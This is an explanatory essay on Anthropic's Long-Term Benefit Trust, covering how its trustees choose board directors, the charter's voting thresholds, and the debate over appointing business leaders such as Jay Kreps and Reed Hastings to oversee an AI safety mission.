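# Directors appointed to Anthropic's board by its Long-Term Benefit Trust

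## How the Trust chooses directors and what those directors can do

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has a board of directors with seven seats. Stockholders elect the whole board at most companies, but at Anthropic they elect three directors, and a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) elects the other four. The Trust's members, called trustees, own no shares in the company and do not sit on its board. Their task is to choose directors who will keep the company to its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

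The Trust has filled its seats slowly. Jay Kreps, a software executive, joined the board in May 2024, and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, joined in May 2025. Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House, was next, followed in April 2026 by Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board. The company had not said that the Trust chose Liddell. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked this out from the company's charter by elimination. Kreps left in May 2026. All four built their careers in business or government, and none in AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Whether such people can protect a safety mission depends partly on how the trustees choose them and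 partly on what a director can do.

### What a board does, and for whom

A board appoints, supervises and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the company's largest decisions. The chief executive and other managers run the business from day to day. When it announced the Trust in 2023, Anthropic explained that this ordinary arrangement favours profit because stockholders elect the directors, can remove them and are the only people who can sue them, and because directors often receive part of their pay in shares.

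Ordinary corporate governance does little harm at many companies, since customers, workers and suppliers can bargain for terms that suit them. The general public has no contract to bargain over. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on such outsiders, such as pollution, an externality. Anthropic argued that the larger a company's externalities, the worse ordinary corporate governance will serve the public. It said that AI's externalities might be larger than any before, ranging from economic disruption to threats to humanity as a whole, and that the law had not caught up.

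Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company under Delaware law whose directors weigh three things: the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into the charter. In 2023 Anthropic stressed that this allows a board to consider the wider consequences of releasing an AI system alongside the effect on returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator before the company's planned stock market listing, states that the company is "required to balance" all three. The two statements are compatible because directors may give up some profit for the public purpose but may not disregard either.

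But the duty to balance interests does not specify how much weight each should get. One director could side with investors in nearly every close case and another in hardly any, and both could claim to have met the duty. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that public benefit status lets directors legally consider the interests of people other than investors but does not make directors answerable to those people. The Trust was meant to provide that accountability.

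### The trustees and their stock

Soon after its founding, Anthropic wrote a forerunner of the Trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its first large investment agreements in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic had lawyers and scholars look for weaknesses in the design. The company then amended its charter to create Class T stock, a special class of shares reserved for the Trust.

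Class T stock carries the right to elect and remove a set number of directors, which has grown on a schedule of dates and funding milestones. The stock has no economic value and carries no vote on other matters that go to stockholders generally. According to loops, the Trust owned a single share after the company consolidated the class a thousand to one in September 2026.

The company must also give the Trust advance notice of certain major steps, which according to loops include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. A *Wall Street Journal* article that appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) credited the Trust with authority to block important decisions. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement for Anthropic,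 described only a right to hear of such decisions beforehand. According to loops, the notice is useful because the Trust can then act through the directors it has elected. If so, the power to block a decision belongs to those directors, who can use it only when they can win a vote.

Who, then, are the trustees? Anthropic's board chose the first five in 2023, after a year of searching and interviewing:

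- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute
- Kanika Bahl, chief executive of Evidence Action, a global health charity
- Neil Buddy Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend
- Zach Robinson, interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, a charity that houses philanthropic projects

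Anthropic's board, which the Trust would later help elect, chose the first trustees. The company has had no power to choose trustees since. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect their successors, much as the directors of a non-profit hospital do. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new trustees and consider their views, but don't have to follow them.

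The Trust is also legally unusual because it is a "purpose trust". An ordinary trust exists for named beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees neglect their interests. A purpose trust serves an aim, in this case the same aim as the company's. Since there are no named beneficiaries to enforce it, the trust agreement gives that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. Other people have no standing to sue, even though the Trust's aim is the long-term benefit of humanity. The company and its stockholders would have a motive to sue if the trustees were too hard on the company, but would mostly lack one if the trustees were too lenient.

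### How the trustees find a director

Much less is public about how the trustees choose directors. In its descriptions of the Trust, Anthropic says that existing trustees choose new trustees "in consultation with the company", and it repeated this in July 2026 when Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, became a trustee. There is no equivalent account for directors. In those descriptions, Anthropic does not specify who suggests names, how many candidates the trustees interview, whether they test a candidate's knowledge of AI risk, or how many trustees must agree.

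When Narasimhan was appointed, Shah said the Trust's role is to appoint directors who will see that Anthropic "responsibly balances its commitment to stockholders and its public benefit mission". He praised Narasimhan for a career spent managing powerful science with care. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, pointed to the more than 35 new medicines whose development and approval Narasimhan had overseen in a heavily regulated industry. Both gave reasons to think him a sound choice, but their remarks don't show who else was considered or what would have ruled a candidate out.

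It is unclear whether management has a say in the choice of directors. Morley and colleagues wrote that the trustees must consult the company on "certain key matters", but the only one they specified was the appointment of trustees. Amodei's warm words about Narasimhan show that management was content with him, but the trustees could have found him on their own, and the company could equally have proposed him.

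The trust agreement could settle the matter, but Anthropic had not published it when the Trust made its first appointments. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained of this, chiefly because stockholders appeared able to overrule the Trust. On October 7, 2026, after all four appointees had taken their seats and one had left, loops found the agreement still unpublished. The charter also refers to a separate "voting agreement", likewise private, to which the Trust seems to be a party. According to loops, it might oblige the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. That is conjecture, but outsiders could not rule it out, and the trustees could have removed the doubt at any time by publishing the agreement.

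### What an appointee can do

Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a new model after some of its safety tests gave worrying results. A Trust-appointed director can demand an explanation, argue for delay and vote against the plan if it comes before the board. The director can also help replace the chief executive, but needs the support of other directors. Four votes are enough to win on a board of seven. Ties are more likely when a seat is empty, and the chief executive breaks them, according to loops's description of the charter.

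The four Trust-appointed directors have the same legal duties as the rest of the board. Hastings, the chief executive Dario Amodei and the director elected by investors all owe the same duty to balance profit and purpose. Trust-appointed directors don't take orders from the trustees. They owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, and must exercise their own judgement; a director who voted to delay a model simply because the trustees had asked would be failing in that duty. These directors differ from the others in that the Trust can dismiss them. Anthropic aptly described the Trust in 2023 as "a different kind of stockholder". An ordinary stockholder who dislikes a board's decisions can try to change the board. The Trust can do the same for its own seats, but it has no shares whose price it might want to protect.

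Removing a director is a crude way to influence the board, since it comes after the vote that provoked it, and a model may be hard to recall once released. The power of removal must therefore work mostly by influencing directors before they vote, because they know that the trustees who decide on their seats care about the mission. That works only if the trustees would really use the power and know enough to tell when they should.

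The trustees rely largely on Anthropic for information. Morley and colleagues describe an agreement under which trustees may request any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for instance to keep customers' data confidential or to avoid effort far out of proportion to the benefit. The trustees also advise the board and senior managers directly. They have a small public platform in the Trust's commentary at the end of the *Public Benefit Report*, which Anthropic (2026) intends to issue every year.

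Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy, and that public benefit and commercial success are aligned in most decisions. It intended the Trust's powers for concerns about extreme events, such as the need to make sure that the company's leaders have reason to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to protect them against theft by foreign states, even when they are tempted to be first to market.

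### Roles under the Responsible Scaling Policy

Such questions come up in practice under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for assessing and limiting the dangers of its models. The board had to approve the first version, of September 2023, and any change to it also needed the board's approval, after consultation with the Trust. Under the second version, the trustees also received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before the company released it.

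Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company now publishes roadmaps with detailed safety goals and Risk Reports, which estimate the combined risk from all its deployed models. According to the policy's version log (Anthropic, 2026), version 3.2 expanded the Trust's role from April 29. The Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the company's choice of reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly. Version 3.3 followed on May 26 and was the latest in the log at the start of July. Its listed changes mainly concern the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and none concern the Trust.

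These powers are a real gain for the trustees, who previously depended on what the company's staff wrote about its models. But they only let the trustees obtain information. A trustee alarmed by an outside review could not halt a release, and would have to persuade the directors to act or replace some of them. The directors would have room to act, since an amendment of April 2, 2026 made explicit that Anthropic may pause development whenever it thinks fit, even where the policy does not require it.

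### Three meanings of "independent"

"Independent" can refer to three separate qualities. Anthropic calls the Trust independent, stock exchanges have their own definition of an independent director, and critics often use the word to mean something else.

Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". They hold no equity in the company, take no share of its profits and receive payment only for their time and service. Anthropic's published descriptions do not set the same condition for the directors whom the trustees elect, so a Trust-appointed director could hold shares and gain when the price rises.

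*Freedom from ties to management* is separate from freedom from a financial stake, since a person with no shares may still be close to the people in charge. Stock exchange rules define an independent director as one with no material tie to the company, but they allow that director to own shares. Anthropic's plans for its listing make some use of an exemption from these rules, and, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Daniela Amodei sits on the board committee that handles nominations. Trustees are also supposed to be independent of management, but Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported that the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. His move is not evidence that he had been lenient as a trustee, but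 it does show that a trustee can hope for a job at the company, which a ban on holding equity does not prevent.

Many people concerned about AI risk care most about whether directors can judge safety questions unaided, and no stock exchange rule tests for this. A director with no shares or friends in management may still be unable to tell whether a set of evaluations would have caught a dangerous capability. The same is true of the trustees who choose the director. Anthropic's S-1 lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, and in 2023 Christiano plainly had that expertise. By late October 2026 the four trustees were Shah, Bernanke, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, with one place vacant. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an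 AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds make that hard to dispute, though Stubbs at least has spent a career deciding whether surprising data can be believed. People with these backgrounds can recognise an evasive answer, and since April 2026 the trustees have been able to call for an outside review, but they would still need someone else to tell them which technical questions to ask.

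## Jay Kreps and the schedule for board seats, 2024

The Trust elected its first director in May 2024, about eight months later than planned. It chose Jay Kreps, co-founder and chief executive of Confluent, whose software moves data between businesses' computer systems. Anthropic announced the appointment on May 29, first citing his record of building and scaling technology companies, which it expected to matter in "the next phase of growth". It also valued his knowledge of data infrastructure and open-source software because it was building products for a growing number of business customers.

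The announcement also mentioned safety. Daniela Amodei praised Kreps's experience of serving customers and leading fast-growing teams, and then his commitment to responsible AI. Neil Buddy Shah, the Trust's chair, was confident that Kreps would guide the company through its expansion while upholding its commitment to safe systems. Kreps hoped to see Anthropic "raise the bar for responsible deployment practices". But unlike his business qualifications, which came from work he had done, his safety qualifications were attitudes that he and his new colleagues professed. Nobody cited an occasion on which he had judged a dangerous technology or held back a product. The emphasis on business was odd, because Anthropic had expected the Trust to stay out of ordinary commercial strategy. In the Trust's defence, a director votes on everything that comes before the board, and managers can easily steer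 one who does not understand the business.

Luke Muehlhauser left the board at the same time to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research among other causes. The remaining directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital, and Kreps. Dario Amodei knows the safety questions well, but as chief executive he cannot supervise himself. Muehlhauser had been the only director from outside the company whose employer worked on AI risk. In the comments on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, one commenter thought his departure was innocent but wished someone focused on safety had replaced him. The commenter also had a "weak impression" that Open Philanthropy could have filled the seat until the Trust took it over, and thought giving it up was a mistake.

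The board also stayed at four directors, because another director left as Kreps joined. Readers had expected the Trust to add a fifth, but that seat stayed empty.

### One, two, then three seats of five

The same week, TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reported the schedule for the Trust's seats. The Trust could elect one of five directors in May 2024, two from July and three from November, according to Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, and a copy of the incorporation documents. Six months earlier, the board of OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned five days later after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and the staff. Anthropic's investors and clients wanted to know whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and Israel told them that it could not.

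These dates follow from a rule in the company's charter. Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) obtained a copy from the State of Delaware and described it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. According to a comment on that post, the last phase would begin on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total, whichever came first. Counting back eight months from November 2024 puts that determination in about March 2024. Fundraising therefore gave the Trust its right to a majority two and a half years before the latest possible date.

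The Trust was much slower to use its rights than to acquire them, as a count of the directors it had publicly appointed shows.

| Date | Seats the Trust could elect, of five | Directors it had publicly appointed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | 1 | 0 |
| May 29, 2024 | 1 | 1 |
| July 2024 | 2 | 1 |
| November 2024 | 3 | 1 |
| May 2025 | 3 | 2 |

The second appointee was Reed Hastings, whose election Anthropic announced in May 2025. He took the empty seat, which the Trust had been free to fill for ten months. All five seats were then occupied, so there was no vacancy for a third appointee. According to another comment on Stein-Perlman's earlier post, the plan had been for the Trust to replace both Muehlhauser and Daniela Amodei in time. If that is right, the trustees may simply have left Amodei in her seat, and this possibility later led to confusion about the number of Trust seats.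 Anthropic did not announce a majority of Trust-appointed directors until April 2026, about seventeen months after the Trust gained the right to one.

The seat had been empty for ten months when Kreps was appointed, and Anthropic's announcement did not mention a schedule. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 description of the arrangement, gave two reasons for increasing the Trust's power in steps: a young company works best with simple governance, and an experimental design may need correcting. Those are reasons for a slow timetable, but this one had turned out fast. Defenders of the Trust have argued that the milestones set the date from which it could elect a director, not a deadline, and that taking a few months to find the right person is worthwhile. Both points are fair, but ten months is a long time to leave a seat empty. A shortage of trustees may have contributed to the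 delay, since two of the original five had left by the time Kreps joined.

Some readers suspected that the Kreps announcement was a response to criticism. One put the chance at about 75 per cent, but said the appointment had probably been in preparation for some time. Others thought the company had wanted to announce it before TIME's article came out, but neither theory explains the eight-month gap.

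### Whether stockholders could overrule the Trust

The criticism came from Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, a website that assessed AI companies' conduct on safety. He posted his argument on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites popular with people who worry about AI risk. He pointed out that Anthropic often cited the Trust as a reason to believe it would put safety ahead of profit, but had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

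Stein-Perlman relied on a provision that Anthropic had disclosed. As Morley and colleagues had explained, the trustees could amend the arrangement together with the stockholders or, until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. But a large enough supermajority of stockholders could also amend it alone, as a "failsafe" against the trustees. Nobody had published the size of that supermajority, and Stein-Perlman reasoned that a few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might own enough shares to reach it. Even without a vote, trustees who knew they could lose their powers might avoid provoking those investors.

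He also took the secrecy as a sign that the terms were weak, because he could hardly imagine how publishing them would hurt Anthropic otherwise. This is the least convincing step in the argument, as companies commonly keep agreements with their investors private, whether or not the terms are embarrassing.

He asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement or, failing that, to give the percentages or let an auditor read the agreement and report on it. He also asked whether and when the Trust had elected anyone, and wanted Anthropic to promise to announce any change to the Trust's powers. He accepted that stockholders might need some power over the Trust in case it collapsed or acted illegitimately.

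Within days, Kreps's appointment showed that the Trust had begun to elect directors, and TIME's timetable satisfied Stein-Perlman about the milestones. Israel also told TIME that neither Amazon nor Google owned voting shares, so neither could elect directors or count towards a supermajority. The Series B stock, much of which the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had originally bought, had no votes either. This resolved the original fear. But when large investors have no votes, the votes of other shareholders count for more, and Israel did not reveal who the voting shareholders were.

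The charter gave the percentages in June. Stockholders could approve a change to the charter's provisions on the Trust in two ways, and both became harder in November 2025, a year after the final phase began.

| Period | Three groups, each voting separately | All voting stock together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Until November 2025 | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A stock, and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% |
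| From November 2025 | 75% of the founders' stock, 50% of the Series A stock, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock | 85% |

The Trust's own stock did not count in either case. At first the separate route required only three simple majorities, not a supermajority. Stein-Perlman called Anthropic's talk of "sufficiently large supermajorities" odd and misleading if it referred to this rule, though he allowed that it might refer to the unpublished trust agreement. The separate route needed the founders' consent, but they could block the other route only if they held more than a quarter of the votes, or more than 15 per cent after November 2025. Outsiders could not tell how many votes the founders held. After trying to work out the shareholdings, Stein-Perlman tentatively judged the thresholds reasonable.

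The change needed the approval of at least 75 per cent of the board as well as that of stockholders. Stein-Perlman saw that this would protect the Trust well once it had elected three of five directors. Two would have been enough, since the other three made up only 60 per cent of the board. But while Kreps was the Trust's only appointee on a board of four, the other directors made up exactly 75 per cent. If the rule counted directors in office rather than seats, they could have outvoted him until Hastings arrived. There is no sign that anyone considered doing this, and from July the trustees could have responded by filling the empty seat. Still, because the appointments were slow, a protection that the Trust already had went unused.

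A voting threshold also limited what a full set of Trust-appointed directors could do. According to loops, earlier versions of the charter required either the investors' director or 61 per cent of the board to approve certain matters listed in a private agreement. Three of five directors make up only 60 per cent of the board, so the three Trust-appointed directors would have needed one more vote on those matters. Outsiders could not know whether the list included, for example, dismissing the chief executive.

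Stein-Perlman had also worried that the company and some stockholders could easily subvert the Trust through their right to enforce it. He later heard from someone independent of Anthropic that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if trustees break the rules. Morley and colleagues had noted in 2023 that the state's law on purpose trusts permits the clause. The explanation Stein-Perlman heard is probably right, but only the agreement would show what counts as a breach.

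### Power on paper and in practice

Even a full set of documents would not have settled how much power the Trust had. Israel had reassured investors partly by pointing out that Trust-appointed directors also owe duties to stockholders. TIME concluded that these directors probably could not act as drastically as OpenAI's board had, and that they would face much the same incentives as the other directors. The second conclusion does not follow, since only the Trust's appointees depend on the trustees for their seats. But the reassurance itself may have made the Trust's power harder for trustees to use, because the company had taught its investors to discount it.

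Readers of Stein-Perlman's first post disagreed about who would win a real conflict. One thought that employees and managers had far more practical power than the board, as events at OpenAI suggested. Another cared most about the power to pause development for months or years, and doubted that Amazon and Google would have invested billions if they thought the Trust or the staff could cause such a pause. Others answered that the investors might think a pause unlikely, or might accept some risk of losing everything for a high expected return. That answer is largely sound, because the investments show that Amazon and Google did not expect a long pause but are weak evidence of who could order one.

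Anthropic believes it must train leading models to do good safety research on them, which takes a great deal of money. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told TIME that if the money ran out, he expected the board to ask whether its duty was to accept a big technology company's terms. A director devoted to the mission might then vote the same way as one devoted to profit.

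### The trustees who left

Two of the five original trustees had left by the time the Trust elected Kreps. Jason Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano resigned before taking a post in April 2024 at the US government's new AI Safety Institute. TIME reported Christiano's resignation but not Matheny's. Stein-Perlman had at first inferred that Matheny was still a trustee, and was disappointed that Anthropic had not shared the news earlier.

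The complaint that followed was more about expertise than numbers. The three remaining trustees, Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, were known mainly for running charities. Stein-Perlman's post was updated to add that it was "maybe quite concerning" if the two AI safety experts had not been replaced by people with similar expertise while the Trust put people from outside the field on the board. Anthropic replied only that the trustees would elect replacements in due course.

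Both men left for respectable reasons, and Matheny's caution suggests that the trustees took conflicts of interest seriously. Their departures also suggest that trustees are hard to recruit. People who understand AI risk well enough to oversee Anthropic are likely to be advising governments about it or working for Anthropic or its competitors, and any of those jobs may rule them out.

The later appointments did not fill the gap. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined in January 2026, Anthropic (2026) cited his experience in law, governance and international affairs. Christopher Stubbs, who joined that October, came closer to filling the gap. He belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. According to Kahn, he had recently written about how to keep research reproducible when AI models give different answers to the same question. That is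 a real problem in the use of AI, but it is very different from Christiano's own research.

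## Reed Hastings and the debate over business leaders, 2025

The Trust's second director was also a technology executive, and far more famous than the first. On May 28, 2025, Anthropic announced that the trustees had appointed Reed Hastings, who was 64 and had run Netflix for 25 years (Reuters, *Netflix co-founder and former CEO Reed Hastings joins Anthropic board*, 2025). He was still Netflix's chairman and a director of Bloomberg, the financial data and news company. He had also sat on the boards of Microsoft from 2007 to 2012 and Facebook from 2011 to 2019.

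Shah said the Trust chose Hastings for his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his "commitment to addressing AI's societal challenges". In its announcement, Anthropic wrote more about his philanthropy than about Netflix. Hastings had given hundreds of millions of dollars to networks of charter schools (publicly funded but independently run) in poor American communities. He sat on the board of one network, KIPP, which has 275 schools. He also supported East African farmers through the charity One Acre Fund, subsidised internet access in Rwanda and helped start a programme there that offered smartphones at about a tenth of the American price.

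Hastings had recently given $50 million to Bowdoin College in Maine, where he had studied mathematics, for a research initiative on AI and humanity. *Reed Hastings says AI will drive a return to humanities* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the money will help the college hire ten new faculty members. They are to study how AI will change work, relationships and education, and to develop ethical frameworks for its use. Anthropic said that these subjects align closely with its research priorities. These subjects do overlap with some of its research, but Anthropic had designed the Trust's powers mainly for extreme events, and nothing in the announcement connected Hastings with those.

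Hastings said that he believed in Anthropic's approach and that the company was "very aware of the economic, social, and safety challenges" of AI. New directors usually make similar statements. He did not indicate what might lead him to oppose the company's managers.

Abram Brown of The Information saw the appointment as commercial. Hastings had joined few boards for a man of his standing, so Brown thought he probably took a seat only when he had something to contribute. Brown thought Anthropic needed help in two areas Hastings knew well: video, where Google and OpenAI already had leading products, and branding a consumer subscription service. Brown added that Hastings must also have learned at Facebook about the dangers of very fast growth, but that surely a company as focused on safety as Anthropic would not need his advice on that.

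Hastings's eight years on Facebook's board may be his most relevant experience. Anthropic wrote that he had seen what happens when companies aren't prepared for the effects of their technology on society. But Mark Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes at Facebook and could have replaced any director who opposed him, so those years are little evidence of whether Hastings can restrain a chief executive.

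### His remarks on AI since joining

Hastings has discussed AI at some length in at least two interviews since he joined the board. In April 2026 he told the podcast *Possible* that the next twenty years would bring an "era of abundance". He expected universities to turn from science and engineering back towards the humanities, and said that with a three-year-old he would be "doubling down on the emotional skills". He thought many companies would employ fewer software engineers, but saw a substantial chance that demand for more software would create other openings.

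*Reed Hastings on life after Netflix and the coming ‘creative destruction’* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026) is an interview Hastings gave in August 2026, two months after he stepped down as Netflix's chairman. He said that AI had become roughly twice as good every year for a decade, and that five more years at that rate would make it 32 times more effective. He concluded that "these things are going to be so much more intelligent than us."

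Hastings used the forecast to discuss business strategy. He compared the yearly gain to a doubling of a company's workforce, which a chief executive could use either to halve the staff or to attack competitors. He expected many companies to attack, and some of today's leaders to fail as Blockbuster did, the video rental chain that Netflix helped to destroy. People who fear that AI could escape human control start from much the same forecast, but they ask how anyone could supervise or correct machines so much cleverer than their makers.

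Neither Quiroz-Gutierrez nor Edgecliffe-Johnson quotes Hastings on catastrophic risk. Their articles are about education, careers and management, so this is only weak evidence about his private views, and he may well discuss such risks on Anthropic's board. His forecast at least shows that he does not consider AI a fad.

In the August interview, Hastings also advised executives to study the likeliest scenarios closely and ignore outlandish ones, such as a comet hitting the planet. That is sensible advice for a company choosing its products, but the Trust exists largely because of events that most managers would consider unlikely, and a director who dismissed them all would be of little use to it. Hastings was talking about competition between companies and did not class an AI catastrophe with comets, but the trustees would still need to know which risks he considers too unlikely to study.

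He also described how lightly he had taken his duties as Netflix's chairman. Stepping down as co-chief executive in January 2023 had cut his working week from 70 hours to one. He compared a chairman to a godparent and called the role "a pretty easy gig", at least while all goes well. He took no part in Netflix's decision in February 2026 to drop an $83 billion deal for Warner Bros. Discovery's studio and streaming business. This approach made sense at Netflix, where he had picked both of his successors and watched them run the company through the pandemic. He did not pick Anthropic's managers, and a director who steps in only when something goes wrong depends on managers to tell him about it.

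### The argument on LessWrong

Some people who worry about AI risk immediately objected to the appointment. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, reposted the announcement on LessWrong under the title *LTBT appoints Reed Hastings to Anthropic's board of directors*. He was excited to add Hastings's business and philanthropic experience to the board, and pleased that more of the Trust's work was now public.

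Most of the replies were unhappy. One commenter asked whether Hastings had ever said or written anything about people losing power to AI, or about catastrophic or existential risks, which are disasters that could kill very many people or end humanity's future. The commenter also complained that the announcement focused on job displacement, which seemed "largely irrelevant" to what a director most needed to supervise. This was a little unfair to Anthropic, because the announcement mentioned work only once, alongside relationships and education, and never mentioned displacement. But the underlying complaint was sound, because the passages about AI were almost entirely about its effects on society and hardly addressed the danger of losing control of it.

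A second commenter argued that because choosing directors is one of the main ways trustees can influence Anthropic, they must choose people who will put the long term ahead of what looks safest in the short term. The commenter assumed that anyone would be bad at this unless there was good evidence otherwise, and asked for that evidence, which nobody in the thread provided. This standard is demanding, but reasonable when a director may be dismissed too late.

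A third commenter thought Hastings's donations resembled those of someone who does not believe in existential risk from AI. The Bowdoin gift did not change this commenter's mind, because the college had thanked Hastings for sharing its conviction that AI makes the liberal arts more essential. But donations are a poor guide to belief, since a person can take AI risk seriously and still think that schools or malaria nets are a better use of a donation. Hatfield-Dodds offers a counterexample in another post. The organisation Lightcone had included him in a fundraising email among people with strong records of thinking about existential risk. He replied that the $1,000 he had given Lightcone was much less than he typically gives each year to GiveWell, which directs money mainly to global health.

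One reader asked who at Anthropic would appoint "a random CEO" who presumably did not care about existential risk, and what they would get out of it. Formally, the trustees had made the choice, not anyone at Anthropic. Another commenter guessed that Hastings looked more stable to investors than the directors who had tried to dismiss Sam Altman at OpenAI. Several of those directors had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. The commenter added sarcastically that investors would find it hard to predict directors who acted over "as unimportant a crime as lying".

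The guess about investors is plausible but unproven. Anthropic had already used the limits on Trust-appointed directors to calm investors in 2024, and appointing a famous executive would also have calmed them. The trustees could also have had their own reasons for wanting Hastings. Several of them had run charities working on health and poverty, and may have thought he shared their concerns.

EA Forum users said little about Hastings, even though they had argued over the Trust the year before. A long post there accusing Anthropic's leaders of breaking their promises had two sentences about him, in which the writer reported finding no evidence that he cared much about AI safety.

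After Hastings joined, a fuller argument took place online about who really controls the board. A defender of the Trust said it was false that Anthropic's managers controlled appointments. The defender complained that critics of company boards rarely knew how boards work or why they take the form they do, although people had spent generations learning how to design them, sometimes in the face of determined opponents. A critic accepted that the Trust had strong legal power but doubted that it used much of it. The critic thought the new directors were unlikely to oversee the company seriously because they lacked expertise and served only part-time. The critic also argued that even a board that worked as good boards normally do would fall far short of what transformative AI requires.

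The critic has the stronger argument on this last point. Most of what people know about boards comes from companies whose worst mistakes ruin their investors, and whose directors can learn from one failure before the next. That knowledge helps in choosing directors who will not be fooled about money, but it helps much less when a product could do irreversible harm to people who have no dealings with the company.

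In 2026, Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, made a similar complaint about the trustees' expertise. But he noted that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. Few people would have predicted that from a career in central banking, which is a reason not to infer too much from Hastings's career either. In Bernanke's case, though, the public has the endorsement as evidence of his views.

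### The case for a business leader

Hastings's defenders can make a good case without claiming that he knows much about AI safety. He has sat on the boards of two of the world's largest technology companies, and he knows from his years as a chief executive how managers present bad news to directors. He built a company worth $325 billion, so Dario Amodei could not easily dismiss him as someone who does not understand the pressures of the job. Hastings also has little reason to fear losing his seat. He is a billionaire who, with his wife, has given more than $1 billion to education, so neither a director's fee nor the hope of another appointment should matter much to him.

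Wealth protects a director from some pressures, but he can still care about profit. Hastings, who now runs a ski resort in Utah, told Edgecliffe-Johnson that he hopes to make "a bunch of money" there because he likes capitalism and considers profit "a good marker". He may also hold Anthropic shares, and a large enough gain on them could tempt even a billionaire.

Defenders can also point to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. The non-profit board had full legal control of the company, but it said little more than that he had not been consistently candid with its members, and most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft. When he returned, most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. On one reading, the directors failed because they did not know how to remove a chief executive. More experienced directors would have gathered their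 evidence, consulted the largest investors, found a successor the staff could accept and explained their decision on the first day. Investors and employees would also have been slower to assume that they had acted rashly.

But OpenAI's board already had a technology executive when it dismissed Altman. Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, voted with the majority to remove him. The removal failed even with D'Angelo's support, and D'Angelo stayed on the board after Altman returned. Still, his vote showed that a business leader may be willing to oppose a powerful chief executive, which critics of Hastings tend to doubt.

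Others draw a different lesson. One participant in the exchange about the Trust praised Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and one of the directors who dismissed Altman, for acting with integrity to protect OpenAI's mission. On this view, Toner and her colleagues did what a safety-minded board should do, and the danger at Anthropic is that directors chosen for their business records would never try. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* drew a third lesson in 2024, that it is dangerous to assume an AI company's real balance of power matches the one on paper.

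These readings are compatible. To stop a chief executive who is taking reckless risks, directors must first recognise the danger and then overrule the executive. Hastings's experience would help far more with the second task. Suppose Amodei told the board that a new model had passed its safety tests, and two researchers privately disagreed. Hastings could insist on hearing from the researchers, notice who stood to gain from an early release and refuse to be hurried. This takes independence from management, which he seems well placed to show. He would still have to decide which side was right about the tests, or at least whose judgement to trust.

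Hastings is better prepared than most executives to follow debates among AI safety researchers. He took a master's degree in computer science and AI at Stanford in the 1980s, and could probably understand a technical briefing that another director could not. But he studied during an earlier wave of AI that, by his own account, did not pan out. The methods have changed almost completely since then, and safety researchers now disagree about systems that did not exist when he was a student.

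Appointing specialists also has drawbacks. The participant who praised Toner pointed out that safety researchers qualified to sit on the board would probably already belong to Amodei's professional circle, and that any the trustees chose would probably find Anthropic's version of responsible development appealing. Hastings came from outside that circle, but his critics rarely count this in his favour, even though they also complain that Anthropic's managers have too much influence over the board.

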